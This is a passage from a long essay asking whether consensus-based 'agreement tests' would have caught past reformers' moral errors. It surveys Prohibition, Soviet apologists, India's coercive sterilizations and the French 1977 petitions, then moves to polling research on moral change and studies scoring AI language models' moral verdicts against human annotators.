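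The government supported Pratt from the beginning. American Heritage's *Great White Father's Little Red Indian School* recounts that Carl Schurz, the Secretary of the Interior, helped him obtain an empty army barracks for the school, which required an act of Congress. Carlisle became the model for many other schools. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) counts 417 federal boarding schools in 37 states or territories, and at least 973 children who died while attending them. It estimates that between 1871 and 1969 the government made more than $23.3 billion (in 2023 dollars) available for these schools and related policies.

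The death toll is a minimum. The department had earlier found about 500 deaths. Investigators also confirmed the identities of 18,624 students, according to the Native news organization ICT, but many more must have attended.

The schools' reputation declined slowly. In 1928 the Meriam Report, a government-commissioned survey, found poor food, overcrowding and heavy child labour. Many schools stayed open for decades afterwards. In the 1970s Native campaigners won laws that gave tribes more control over education and made it harder for officials to remove children from their families. President Biden apologized for the schools in October 2024, as the department had recommended.

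In 1892, Pratt would easily have passed a test judged by a panel of congressmen. Native parents would probably have failed him, but few testers would have thought to ask them, and many Native Americans did not become citizens until 1924.

### Prohibition

Campaigners against alcohol had better evidence of harm than Pratt or the eugenicists. Drunken husbands beat their wives and spent the rent money, and married women had few ways to escape. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, also campaigned for women's suffrage. Many progressives, including the social reformer Jane Addams, came to support a national ban on alcohol. So did the eugenicist Irving Fisher, who expected sober workers to produce much more.

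Prohibition was a minority position for decades, but by January 1919 enough states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment to ban the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from the following year. Eventually 46 of the 48 states ratified it. Opponents included brewers, many trade unionists, and Catholic and German immigrants, whom the campaigners often looked down on.

Economists estimate that under Prohibition drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60% or 70% as smugglers and illegal bars met the demand. Deaths from liver cirrhosis also fell. But gangs grew rich, officials took bribes, and some drinkers died from industrial alcohol that the government had required manufacturers to poison. Many former supporters changed their minds. Pauline Sabin, a wealthy Republican who had welcomed the ban for her sons' sake, founded a women's organization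 for repeal in 1929. The Depression strengthened her case, since legal alcohol would bring in taxes and create jobs. In 1933 nearly three quarters of those who voted for delegates to the states' ratifying conventions chose repeal.

Public-health researchers still argue that high alcohol taxes and limited opening hours save lives, so only the national ban clearly counts as a rejected cause. People rejected the ban more because of its results than because their moral principles had changed, since few had ever thought drunkenness was good.

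A test that judged moral views by whether state legislators agreed with them would have passed the prohibitionists in 1919. A test using ordinary voters might have done the same, since Oregon's voters, who rejected compulsory sterilization in 1913, adopted statewide prohibition a year later. The lawyer Clarence Darrow, who defended John Scopes in 1925, opposed both eugenics and Prohibition. By present standards he was right about both, but many educated progressives of his time would have marked him down for each position.

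### Praise for the Soviet Union

Sidney Webb, another early eugenicist, made his most notorious mistake in old age, when he and his wife Beatrice praised Soviet communism. The Webbs had spent their lives studying poverty and local government in Britain, and had helped found the London School of Economics. They toured the Soviet Union in 1932. Three years later they published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, which ran to more than a thousand pages, and they dropped the question mark from the title when they reissued it in 1937.

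The Webbs admired the Soviet Union's economic planning, free health care and admission of women to the professions. Its claim to have abolished unemployment was attractive when several million people were out of work in Britain and America. But the Webbs relied heavily on official documents, which described how the Soviet system was supposed to work. They denied that Stalin was a dictator, and explained reports of mass famine largely as exaggerations of a partial crop failure and peasant resistance. More than five million people had starved to death. In 1937 and 1938, as the second edition of their book went on sale, the Soviet police shot about 680,000 more.

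Better information was available. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had visited in 1920 and come back hostile. Malcolm Muggeridge, who was married to Beatrice's niece, reported on the famine in the *Manchester Guardian* in 1933. Yet many writers and scientists shared the Webbs' enthusiasm, and the Left Book Club, which had tens of thousands of members, distributed a cheap edition of their book. Stalin lost many Western admirers when he made a pact with Hitler in 1939. More turned away in 1956, when his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and then sent tanks into Hungary.

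The Webbs' praise probably made some readers less willing to believe the famine's victims. It didn't cause the famine, so it did much less harm than the schools or the sterilizations.

Most British voters or members of Parliament in 1935 would have rejected the Webbs' favorable verdict on Soviet Communism. Even the Labour Party, which the Webbs had helped to build, repeatedly refused to let the Communist Party affiliate with it. But if asked on a test whether a government may starve its peasants, the Webbs would presumably have said no, like everyone else. They thought the Soviet government hadn't done so. Their values were still open to criticism, since they also admired the resolve of the officials who drove richer peasants off their land, and a test question about those expulsions might have revealed more about what they valued.

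### Coercive population control

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Paul Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to help India sterilize every man with three or more children. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause", he wrote, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints. Like many eugenicists before him, he argued that an emergency justified compulsion.

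Many experts agreed that population growth was an urgent problem. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, notes that a United Nations conference in 1972 placed it among the most urgent items on the world's agenda. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha as writing that everyone in India acknowledged that family planning was vital to the nation's survival. But compulsion went well beyond existing practice. In September 1976, the Harvard researcher Warwick wrote in *Compulsory Sterilization in India* that the laws Indian states were then preparing would be the first known to apply compulsory sterilization to a whole population.

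The strictest of these came from Maharashtra, the state that includes Bombay, where legislators had voted that July to require sterilization of one partner in couples with three or more children. According to *India's Compulsory Sterilization Laws*, the state never brought the act into force. Officials used other methods. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed thousands of opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay gave the states sterilization quotas, and officials who missed their targets could lose their pay. People needed proof of sterilization to get things like ration cards, rickshaw licences and medical care.

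Sometimes the police rounded people up for sterilisation. One night in November 1976 they surrounded Uttawar, a mainly Muslim village south of Delhi. Most of the men fled, but Mohammad Deenu and 14 friends let the police take them, hoping to save the village from something worse. After eight days in custody he had a vasectomy. He told the story in his late nineties in Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* (2025).

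The headline overstates the number of men sterilized. The historian Matthew Connelly, quoted in Econlib (2008), gives figures of 6.2 million vasectomies and about 2 million operations on women in a single year, with 1,774 deaths by the official count. The number of operations was more than three times the previous year's. Nobody knows how many of the eight million people freely agreed. The Associated Press reported in The Michigan Daily's *India birth control a shambles* (1979) that police had rounded up hundreds of thousands of men, but the threat of losing a ration card could pressure people into sterilization as effectively as the police could.

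Warwick had anticipated much of this. He proposed that compulsion could be justified only if population growth was a clear danger, voluntary methods had failed, compulsion was likely to work, and it would fall fairly on all castes and classes. India fell short of these conditions. Large parts of the countryside had no basic family-planning service, so voluntary methods had not been properly tried there. In an earlier campaign in the state of Uttar Pradesh, officials under pressure to meet quotas had targeted the people least able to resist. The lowest castes made up 29% of the state's population but accounted for 49% of the supposedly voluntary vasectomies.

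Indira Gandhi, expecting to win, called an election for March 1977. Newspapers could now report the abuses, and more than half of the election coverage mentioned them. Her Congress Party lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states where sterilizations had risen most, although it had won 80% of those seats at the previous election. Gandhi also lost her own seat. The new government abandoned compulsory sterilization. Higher-yielding wheat and rice helped avert the famines that Ehrlich had predicted.

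Voters were also punishing Gandhi for jailing her opponents, so the result didn't reflect only their views on sterilization. But a panel of northern Indian voters in 1977 would surely have failed the advocates of sterilization, though Western aid officials might have passed them. The World Bank had pressed India to sterilize more people, and its president, Robert McNamara, spoke approvingly of the programme, according to The New York Sun's *Birth Control*.

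### Alexander's comparison with eugenics

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that people hardly care about coercive sterilization unless it involves eugenics. By his account, Francis Galton's ideas led to several hundred thousand forced sterilizations without Galton's consent, while Paul Ehrlich's led to several million with Ehrlich's full support. University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020. Ehrlich won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize in 1990, became a fellow of the Royal Society in 2012, and said in 2015 that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he wrote *The Population Bomb* again.

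Ehrlich died in March 2026, after Alexander wrote this, and his obituaries provide a small test of Alexander's claim. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) lists his many awards and doesn't mention India's sterilizations. Kovarik says that Ehrlich was willing to consider forced sterilization but leaves out what happened in India. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, written for *Nature*, says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Two of the three obituaries omit India's sterilizations, which fits Alexander's claim fairly well, although obituaries tend to be kind, especially when the dead man's university writes them.

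Alexander's numbers are less fair to Ehrlich, because India had started a national family-planning programme in 1952 and Ehrlich's book was only one influence on what it became. The numbers also count only sterilizations, not the Nazis' murders of disabled and mentally ill people, which Alexander mentions elsewhere in the essay. Those murders are a good reason for eugenics to have the worse reputation.

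Some people did condemn the coercion in India, though little of the condemnation reached the movement's Western supporters. Indian voters threw out the government responsible within two years, whereas most eugenic laws lasted for decades. Warwick objected while the campaign was under way, though he too noticed a double standard among writers who cited United Nations declarations against political repression in Chile but overlooked them on population control. History News Network's *Matthew Connelly*, a review of Connelly's history of the movement, concedes that population planners were "inexcusably quiet for too long" about India and China.

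The movement's supporters may have escaped condemnation because their victims were poor and lived far from the committees that award scientific prizes, rather than because of the movement's aim. Japan's sterilization law was openly eugenic, yet its victims waited until 2019 for any compensation. The Alabama clinic that sterilized the Relf sisters was part of a federal family-planning programme, but their case caused an outcry and led to new rules. These two examples suggest that condemnation depends at least as much on whether victims can make themselves heard as on why officials sterilized them.

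The aims of eugenics and population control can also be hard to separate. *Eugenics today* (Wilson 2018) lists India among the countries where eugenic sterilization continued into the 2010s. When officials sterilize mainly people from the lowest castes, the result is close to what a eugenicist would have wanted, even if the officials' stated aim is only a smaller population.

Alexander's narrower point holds despite these objections. People remember eugenics as a movement of educated reformers that went wrong, but few remember population control that way. Anyone who lists reformers' causes that were later rejected from memory will probably miss some, as defenders of agreement tests suspect.

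### The French petitions of 1977

In January 1977 *Le Monde* printed an open letter in support of three men who had spent more than three years in custody awaiting trial for sexual offences against children under 15. Its 69 signatories included Jean-Paul Sartre, Simone de Beauvoir, Roland Barthes and two future government ministers. That May about 80 intellectuals, including Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, asked the commission revising the penal code to repeal or greatly relax the laws on sex between adults and minors.

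After the protests of 1968, many French intellectuals saw sexual law as a tool of repression, and they presented loosening the law on sex with minors as a recognition of children's freedom. They could point to an injustice in the law, which set the age of consent at 15 for heterosexual acts but 18 for homosexual ones until Parliament abolished the difference in 1982. The petitioners treated a law that protected children as if it were unjust in the same way.

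Some writers, including Marguerite Duras and Hélène Cixous, refused to sign the first letter. The petitions had little direct effect, since Parliament did not grant their main demand. But they lent respectability to men like the novelist Gabriel Matzneff, who had drafted the January letter and wrote openly about his abuse of children. He kept winning literary prizes until 2013. In 2020 Vanessa Springora, whom he had begun abusing when she was 14, published a memoir that turned opinion against him and his defenders. In 2021 France made it rape for an adult to have sex with a child under 15, whether or not the child appeared to consent, with an exception for couples close in age.

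A panel of ordinary French voters would very likely have failed the petitioners in 1977, though one made up of the most famous writers in Paris might have passed them.

### What the test would have caught

For nearly all of these causes, whether the advocates passed would have depended on which plausible panel the testers chose. To compare the causes on equal terms, suppose the testers always chose legislators from the country or state where the advocates lived or wanted the policy, at about the time the cause was strongest.

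| Cause | Panel of legislators | Likely result for its advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary confinement | American states, 1845 | Fail |
| Boarding schools | US Congress, 1892 | Pass |
| Prohibition | American states, 1919 | Pass |
| Praise for the Soviet Union | British Parliament, 1935 | Fail |
| Coercive population control | Maharashtra, 1976 | Pass |
| French petitions | French Parliament, 1977 | Fail |

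The population-control result is the least certain. Maharashtra's legislators voted during an emergency, while many opposition politicians were in jail. Ehrlich might have done worse with an American panel, since he complained in his book about Americans who were horrified by the idea of tying food aid to population control.

The test would have failed three of the six and passed the other three, along with the supporters of compulsory sterilization in the 1930s. Legislators agree with their own laws, so this panel passes the causes that became law, which usually do the most damage. Failing the Webbs would not have saved any Ukrainian peasants. Solitary confinement is a partial exception, because most American states considered Pennsylvania's experiment and chose not to copy it.

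A panel of people who would have to live under a policy would sometimes have been better at judging it, as Native parents and Indian villagers probably would have been. But its members would also have their own interests, and could be right, as brewers would have been about Prohibition, or wrong, as burglars would be about burglary.

The result is worse if the testers use only settled cases. Legislators argued about prisons, alcohol and Communism, so testers would probably have dropped those cases. The advocates could then have passed the test on the remaining cases, as with sterilization. Only the French petitioners clearly disagreed with their neighbours on a question that testers would have considered settled.

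## How often educated moral opinion has been ahead or astray

A fair count of how often educated reformers are right has to include moral positions regardless of what became of them, so a list of only failed causes or only famous victories is not enough. Opinion polls come fairly close to such a count, because pollsters have asked the public the same moral questions for decades without knowing which answers would gain ground.

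### Why some moral views gain ground

The General Social Survey has recorded American adults' opinions on moral issues since 1972. Most of these opinions have since become more liberal, but acceptance of gay rights has grown much faster than acceptance of abortion. In *Trends in public opinion*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of argument people can give for each view.

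Strimling and colleagues use a distinction from moral psychology between individualizing arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and binding arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. Nearly everyone thinks individualizing arguments matter, but mainly conservatives think binding arguments do. People usually defend gay marriage on grounds of fairness and liberty and oppose it on grounds of purity and authority, so its supporters have what Strimling calls an argument advantage, meaning that more people will accept their arguments.

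The researchers measure the advantage by survey. They ask people a moral question, show them a list of general arguments such as "someone acts unfairly", and ask which ones support their own answer and which ones the other side would use. The score is the average share of people who think an individualizing argument supports the view, minus the average share who think one supports the opposite view. It can run from −1 to 1. People who disagree about an issue give very similar scores. On 27 issues, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' scores was 0.92, according to Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*

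A simple model shows how the advantage could move a whole population. Suppose a town has 400 liberals and 400 conservatives, and half of each group supports a view with an argument advantage. Each year everyone hears one argument from a townsperson picked at random. The argument converts 10% of listeners who disagree with it, or 5% if they are liberals hearing the weaker side.

Of the 100 liberal opponents who hear a supporter, 10 change their minds. Of the 100 liberal supporters who hear an opponent, 5 do, so support among liberals rises from 200 to 205. Ten conservatives switch in each direction, so their support stays at 200. In the second year, conservatives are slightly more likely to hear from a supporter, and their support begins to rise too.

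Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give the general version. Let *L* and *C* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the view, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *P* the share of everyone who holds it. Let *d* be the chance of hearing an argument, *s* the chance that a suitable argument persuades, and *a* the size of the advantage. Then in each period

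change in *L* = *ds*[(1 − *L*)*P* − (1 − *a*)*L*(1 − *P*)]

change in *C* = *dsq*(*L* − *C*)

Under the second equation, conservatives move towards the view only while more liberals than conservatives hold it, and the larger the gap, the faster they move.

Liberals lead in this model because arguments from loyalty, authority and purity don't persuade them. The model doesn't assume that they are wiser or better informed. Ignoring such arguments is an advantage if loyalty, authority and purity never matter morally, but if they sometimes do, the same process would lead a society into error just as easily, and liberals would adopt the mistaken view first.

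### What the polls show

In 2019 Strimling and three colleagues tested the theory using 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) summarizes the result: a view's argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. Binding arguments explained very little. Liberals and conservatives mostly moved in the same direction, with liberals ahead.

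*Was There a Culture War?*, by Baldassarri and Park, found much the same pattern between the parties in a different survey. Democrats were early to adopt progressive views on gay rights, gender roles, sexual behaviour and marijuana, and Republicans adopted them later. The gap between the parties therefore widened at first, which observers could mistake for a sign that the parties were moving in opposite directions. The parties did diverge on economic issues and civil rights.

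The theory also works outside the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) examined 98 American issues and 108 British ones in *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues in the United States and the United Kingdom*. On the 27 issues polled in both countries, opinion had changed in very similar ways. Both publics came to accept homosexuality quickly and sex before marriage more slowly, and support for the death penalty fell.

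The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and the worldwide change in opinion was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and grew fastest. The odds that a person would call homosexuality justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9 every ten years, enough to raise acceptance in a country from 30% to 45%.

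The clearest failure was on immigrants' rights. People in Greece and the United States thought individualizing arguments strongly favoured giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell in the countries surveyed. Support also fell slightly for the principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. Few people would call that moral progress just because opinion moved that way.

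### The forecasts to 2030

A theory that fits past trends may have been fitted to them, so predicting future changes is a better test. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) gives forecasts for 102 American opinions at two-year intervals up to 2030.

The first test of the method used what pollsters knew in 2010 to predict 63 opinions in 2018. The forecasts were typically off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for assuming that nothing would change and 5.3 for extending past trends.

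The first real test went less well. The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey until the following winter and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the internet, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. On the 60 opinions it covered, the forecasts missed by about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for assuming no change. That difference met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but it was small, and extending past trends did equally well.

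*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* reports that its forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, when guessing would have got about half. They did worst on free speech for people who want the army to take over the government. Interviewing for the survey had begun the month before a crowd attacked the United States Capitol in January 2021, and the researchers think the attack and the protests after the police killing of George Floyd moved some opinions abruptly. The success rate rises to 76% without 14 opinions connected to these events, but the researchers decided to leave them out only after seeing the results, so the 68% is the safer figure.

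In 2021 the forecasts were especially accurate on homosexuality, but acceptance has since fallen. Gallup (2025) found that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and stayed there for the next two years. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak*, it was 62% in 2026, the lowest since 2016, and support for same-sex marriage was 65%, six points below its peak.

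Strimling's theory allows for temporary setbacks, so a few years of decline don't refute it. But acceptance of homosexuality is the theory's best example, and if it were still falling in 2030, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The decline also shows that a rising trend doesn't prove a view will win.

Grading moral judges against such forecasts of future consensus would change few verdicts. The typical opinion moved by less than 7 points between 2010 and 2018, so the majority view would rarely have changed except on questions where the public was already closely divided.

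### Whether the arguments really persuade people

The polls show that certain views spread, but causes other than persuasion could produce the same pattern. Jansson and Strimling tried to observe persuasion directly in a 2018 experiment. They asked Americans how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later they asked again, this time showing some people a short individualizing argument for each statement, others a binding argument, and the rest no argument.

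For example, the individualizing argument for same-sex marriage was that denying it is discrimination, and the binding argument was that stable marriages make for a stable society. Conservatives tend to like some of the other statements, such as that pornography should be illegal and that cutting military funding would be a mistake.

| Average change in agreement | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
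| No argument | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Binding argument | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| Individualizing argument | +5.6 | +5.7 |

The results fit the theory. Individualizing arguments moved both groups about nine points more than no argument did, and binding arguments moved only conservatives. But the effects are small on a 200-point scale, and nobody checked whether they lasted. About a fifth of the people who finished the study failed attention checks, so the researchers excluded them and analyzed the remaining 375.

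Survey evidence from Eriksson and colleagues also supports this. They found that liberals who often discuss politics hold more of the liberal moral opinions than liberals who seldom do, while among conservatives discussion makes little difference. This could also mean that people with strong liberal opinions enjoy talking about them.

The experiment is discouraging in one respect for judging moral vanguards, because two or three sentences about harm or fairness made people, on average, more favourable to whatever statement they accompanied. Eugenicists made such arguments too, promising to spare future children from suffering and to relieve taxpayers of an unfair burden. If researchers had measured argument advantage in 1912, among people who believed what the textbooks said about heredity, compulsory sterilization might well have scored highly. The model assumes that argument advantages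 stay fixed, which seems roughly true of the past few decades but may not hold when people change their minds about the facts.

### Education as a predictor

Educated Americans have more often than not been early to adopt moral views that later became common. In a 2006 study of polls going back to the 1930s, the sociologists Claude Fischer and Michael Hout concluded that younger, more urban and more educated people usually took up new positions first (quoted in Baldassarri and Park). The issues included whether married women should work for pay, whether people would vote for a black, Jewish or female presidential candidate, and whether black and white people should be allowed to marry. Abortion and the death penalty were important exceptions.

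Schnabel's *Education and Attitudes toward Interpersonal and State-Sanctioned Violence* (2018) describes the link between schooling and liberal attitudes as among the most consistent findings in opinion research. College itself may cause part of this link. *College and the "Culture War"* followed young Americans through four rounds of interviews and found that higher education made most students' moral concerns more liberal.

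Intelligence seems to matter separately. In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) examined 35 policies. After allowing for education, income, age and other characteristics, they found that people who did better on a test of verbal ability were more likely to support policies with an argument advantage. For example, these people were more likely to support legal abortion and less likely to want a library to remove a book that argued in favour of homosexuality. Support for removing such a book fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018.

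Across the 35 policies, argument advantage had a correlation of 0.79 with the trend in public support and 0.85 with the effect of verbal ability. These two numbers put a limit on the third correlation, between the trend and the effect of verbal ability. It can't be lower than

0.79 × 0.85 − √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.35

People with high verbal ability tended to favour the policies that were gaining support. This is some evidence for Michael Huemer's view that intelligent people are better at seeing past prevailing norms. But the researchers pooled several decades of answers, so the figure doesn't show how far ahead of others these people were, or whether the policies were good.

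*The Value Clarification Hypothesis* reports that schooling strongly predicts liberal moral attitudes among liberals but has almost no connection with them among strong conservatives. The paper finds the same pattern in New Zealand and suggests that education helps people bring their opinions into line with values they already have. If so, education makes liberals more consistently liberal without giving people a general ability to foresee moral change. In recent decades, opinion has happened to move in the liberals' direction.

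### Where the educated were not ahead

The Vietnam War is the best American counterexample. In January 1971 Gallup asked whether Congress should bring all the troops home by the end of the year. Among people with an opinion, 80% of those with only a grade-school education said yes, as did 75% of those who had gone to high school and 60% of those who had gone to college. James Loewen, who reprints the figures in *Lies My Teacher Told Me* (1995), found that most audiences he asked guessed the opposite, presumably because they remembered the campus protests.

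In later decades about seven Americans in ten told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake. So the least educated were closest to the later view, although many people who wanted to leave thought the war was costly or hopeless rather than immoral. The gap was also small enough that a panel of college graduates would have given the same verdict as a panel of everyone else, though by a narrower margin.

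Samuel Fitoussi says that university graduates in the Soviet Union were two to three times as likely as high-school graduates to support the Communist Party, and that managers supported communist ideology much more than farm workers did. Both claims appear in *Why Intellectuals Are Wrong* (Minding the Campus, 2025), a set of extracts from his book.

Even if these ratios are right, they are poor evidence about whether educated people adopt moral views before the public does, because Communism was the official doctrine of the state. People who wanted senior jobs had good reasons to profess it, and graduates had more to lose than farm workers by giving a pollster the wrong answer. The figures suggest that educated people conform to a government when their careers depend on it, which is Fitoussi's own theory.

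About 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi Party at some point, several times the rate among Germans in general, as the historian Michael Kater showed in *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989). Most joined after Hitler had taken power, when membership helped a career and the regime was driving Jewish doctors out of their posts. This is a strong argument against using a profession as the panel for an agreement test, since an entire profession can be bribed or frightened into a consensus.

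Fitoussi also repeats the historian Paul Johnson's claim that Hitler did better among students and professors than among the population as a whole. The claim is fair for students, since the Nazi students' league took control of the national students' union in 1931, about eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor. It is much less accurate for professors, few of whom had joined the party before 1933, though many did soon afterwards.

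The students adopted a view early, and the country followed. A researcher who scored them in 1938 by the opinions then dominant in Germany would have concluded that they were ahead of their time.

Some of Fitoussi's other evidence has no comparison group. He notes that more than half of the men at the 1942 Wannsee Conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, held doctorates. But they were mostly senior civil servants and SS officers, and law doctorates were common among senior German officials. His evidence about the educated backgrounds of the Khmer Rouge's leaders has the same problem, because educated people lead most political movements. To show that education makes people more prone to atrocity, Fitoussi would need to compare these officials and leaders with equally powerful people who had less schooling.

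### Gamson's protest groups

Polls began only in the 1930s, and they record what people think rather than what reformers propose. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson instead drew a random sample of groups that had challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945, ending up with 53. They included abolitionists, trade unions, the League of American Wheelmen, which wanted better roads for cyclists, and the German American Bund, which admired Hitler.

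Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained any of the benefits the group had sought.

| Outcome | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and new benefits | 20 | 38% |
| New benefits only | 6 | 11% |
| Acceptance only | 5 | 9% |
| Neither | 22 | 42% |

Of the 53 groups, 26 (49%) won something they had asked for. Their aims made a great difference. Only 1 of the 16 groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power won any benefits, compared with 25 of the other 37.

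Gamson sampled groups without regard to their fame, so his study avoids much of the survivorship bias that distorts lists of heroes. Some remains, because a group had to leave enough records for historians to study. He also counted only benefits that arrived during a group's campaign or within fifteen years of its end, so a group whose cause succeeded fifty years later counts as a failure.

### Why none of these is the rate in dispute

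Critics and defenders of agreement tests disagree about how many dissenters are right, which the formula for the foresighted share of rejected candidates needs as an input. Gamson measured how many groups won. To get from one to the other, let *W* be the share of positions that win, *r* the share that are right, *x* the chance that a right position wins, and *y* the chance that a mistaken one does. Then

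*W* = *rx* + (1 − *r*)*y*, so *r* = (*W* − *y*) / (*x* − *y*)

Gamson's figure of 49% is compatible with very different values of *r*, even if right causes always have a better chance than mistaken ones.

| Chance that a right cause wins | Chance that a mistaken cause wins | Share of causes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 18% |
| 70% | 30% | 48% |
| 60% | 20% | 73% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. To find out, a researcher would have to decide which causes were right without looking at which ones won. If right and mistaken causes were equally likely to win, the researcher could not estimate *r* from the success rate.

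Strimling's results have the same limitation. They help to predict which views will spread, but the polls can't show whether the change is for the better. Anyone who already believes that individualizing arguments are the morally important ones can welcome the trends, while someone who thinks a society also needs loyalty and respect for authority will see them as a gradual mistake.

The forty-four-year period is also short, about the length of a working life, and American moral opinion moved mostly one way during it. A similar survey of American doctors from 1890 to 1930 would have shown the most progressive of them steadily winning the argument for sterilization. Pollsters also tend to ask about issues that already divide the public. They seldom ask about a position that only a few hundred reformers hold, so polls miss most vanguard positions early on.

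The answer also depends on who counts as the vanguard. In 1971, college graduates as a group were behind the rest of the country on Vietnam, but the students marching against the war were ahead of nearly everyone. In 1913, Oregon's reformers were further from today's view of sterilization than its voters were. Fitoussi's examples of intellectuals are mostly famous writers who praised dictators, while Fischer and Hout count all Americans with enough years of schooling as educated. A researcher could get a high or a low success rate for the same century by choosing between these groups.

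### A study that would count vanguard positions

None of these researchers listed the moral positions that educated reformers held on some past date, randomly sampled them, and judged each one in the sample. Gamson came closest, but he sampled organizations rather than positions and scored them by their success. A study that sampled and judged positions this way is feasible, and most of the necessary documents are in libraries.

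The researchers would first choose several dates, such as 1880, 1910, 1940 and 1970. For each date they would collect the resolutions of reform congresses, the platforms of small parties, petitions, and essays in the leading reviews. They would use only documents from the time, so that nobody's later fame affected the list. They would keep a position if its supporters were mostly educated people and if a law, a vote or a poll showed that most people disagreed.

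Next they would divide broad programmes into separate proposals, for example by splitting the eugenics of 1910 into compulsory sterilization, marriage certificates, and prizes for healthy families. Otherwise the result would depend on whether a historian counted the movement as one error or as several positions of different merit.

The researchers would draw perhaps 300 positions at random from the full list. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for a share near one half, compared with 13 for a sample of 53. They would rewrite each position in modern language, without names or dates, and ask judges of widely differing moral and religious views whether it was right. A judge may be less certain whether the state should confine certain people "for their own protection" without knowing that the proposal dates from 1913.

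The judges would also need to say whether they rejected a position for its values or its factual claims, and how much harm it would do if adopted. A simple tally counts a mistaken view about Sunday concerts the same as one about sterilization, but ten small successes wouldn't make up for one programme that mutilated tens of thousands of people.

Two comparison samples would make the result much more useful. One would cover positions that most people held at the same dates. A 40% success rate for reformers would be far worse than that of conventional opinion if the latter was right 90% of the time on the same questions, but only slightly worse if it was right half the time. The other sample would cover unpopular positions held by people whom reformers considered backward, such as Catholic opponents of sterilization. It would show whether educated dissenters are right more often than other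 dissenters.

The judges would still have the blind spots of their own time. The researchers could reduce this problem by reporting separately the positions on which judges of very different outlooks agree, and by publishing every judgment so that later generations could redo the scoring. They could also record a random sample of the moral positions that educated reformers hold against prevailing opinion in 2026. Historians could then score those positions in fifty years without having to guess which causes had been forgotten.

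## Does the human record apply to AI judges?

Gamson's protest groups, Oregon's reformers and the French petitioners were all people, and an AI judge gets its moral views differently. Today's leading AIs are language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to give answers people approve of. The record of human dissenters is a good guide to such a judge only if the judge makes mistakes in much the same ways.

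### How testers score AI judges now

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 33 asked for reasons. Ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds even if it didn't match a particular answer. This is still a test of agreement, though a more lenient one, because someone has to set the bounds.

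Almost all of these evaluations presented scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Three tested whether a model could recognize when it needed more information, and one required the model to find the relevant details in a stream of unfiltered information. A judge reading the evidence against Carrie Buck would need both abilities.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* shows most clearly what scoring by verdicts misses. The researchers, all at the University of Ljubljana, chose 500 short cases from an existing test, 100 in each of five areas: everyday wrongs, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and their majority verdict became the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the key on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases.

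Many of these cases were unsettled. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time on average, which implies that the three annotators split two to one on about 18% of the cases. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background.

In three of the areas, the annotators and the models also chose reasons from a fixed list. For everyday wrongs, they could tick several principles, such as harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked. If one ticks harm and honesty and the other ticks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. Where judges had to choose a single reason, the researchers counted how often the judges chose the same one.

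| Reasons chosen | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind duties (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
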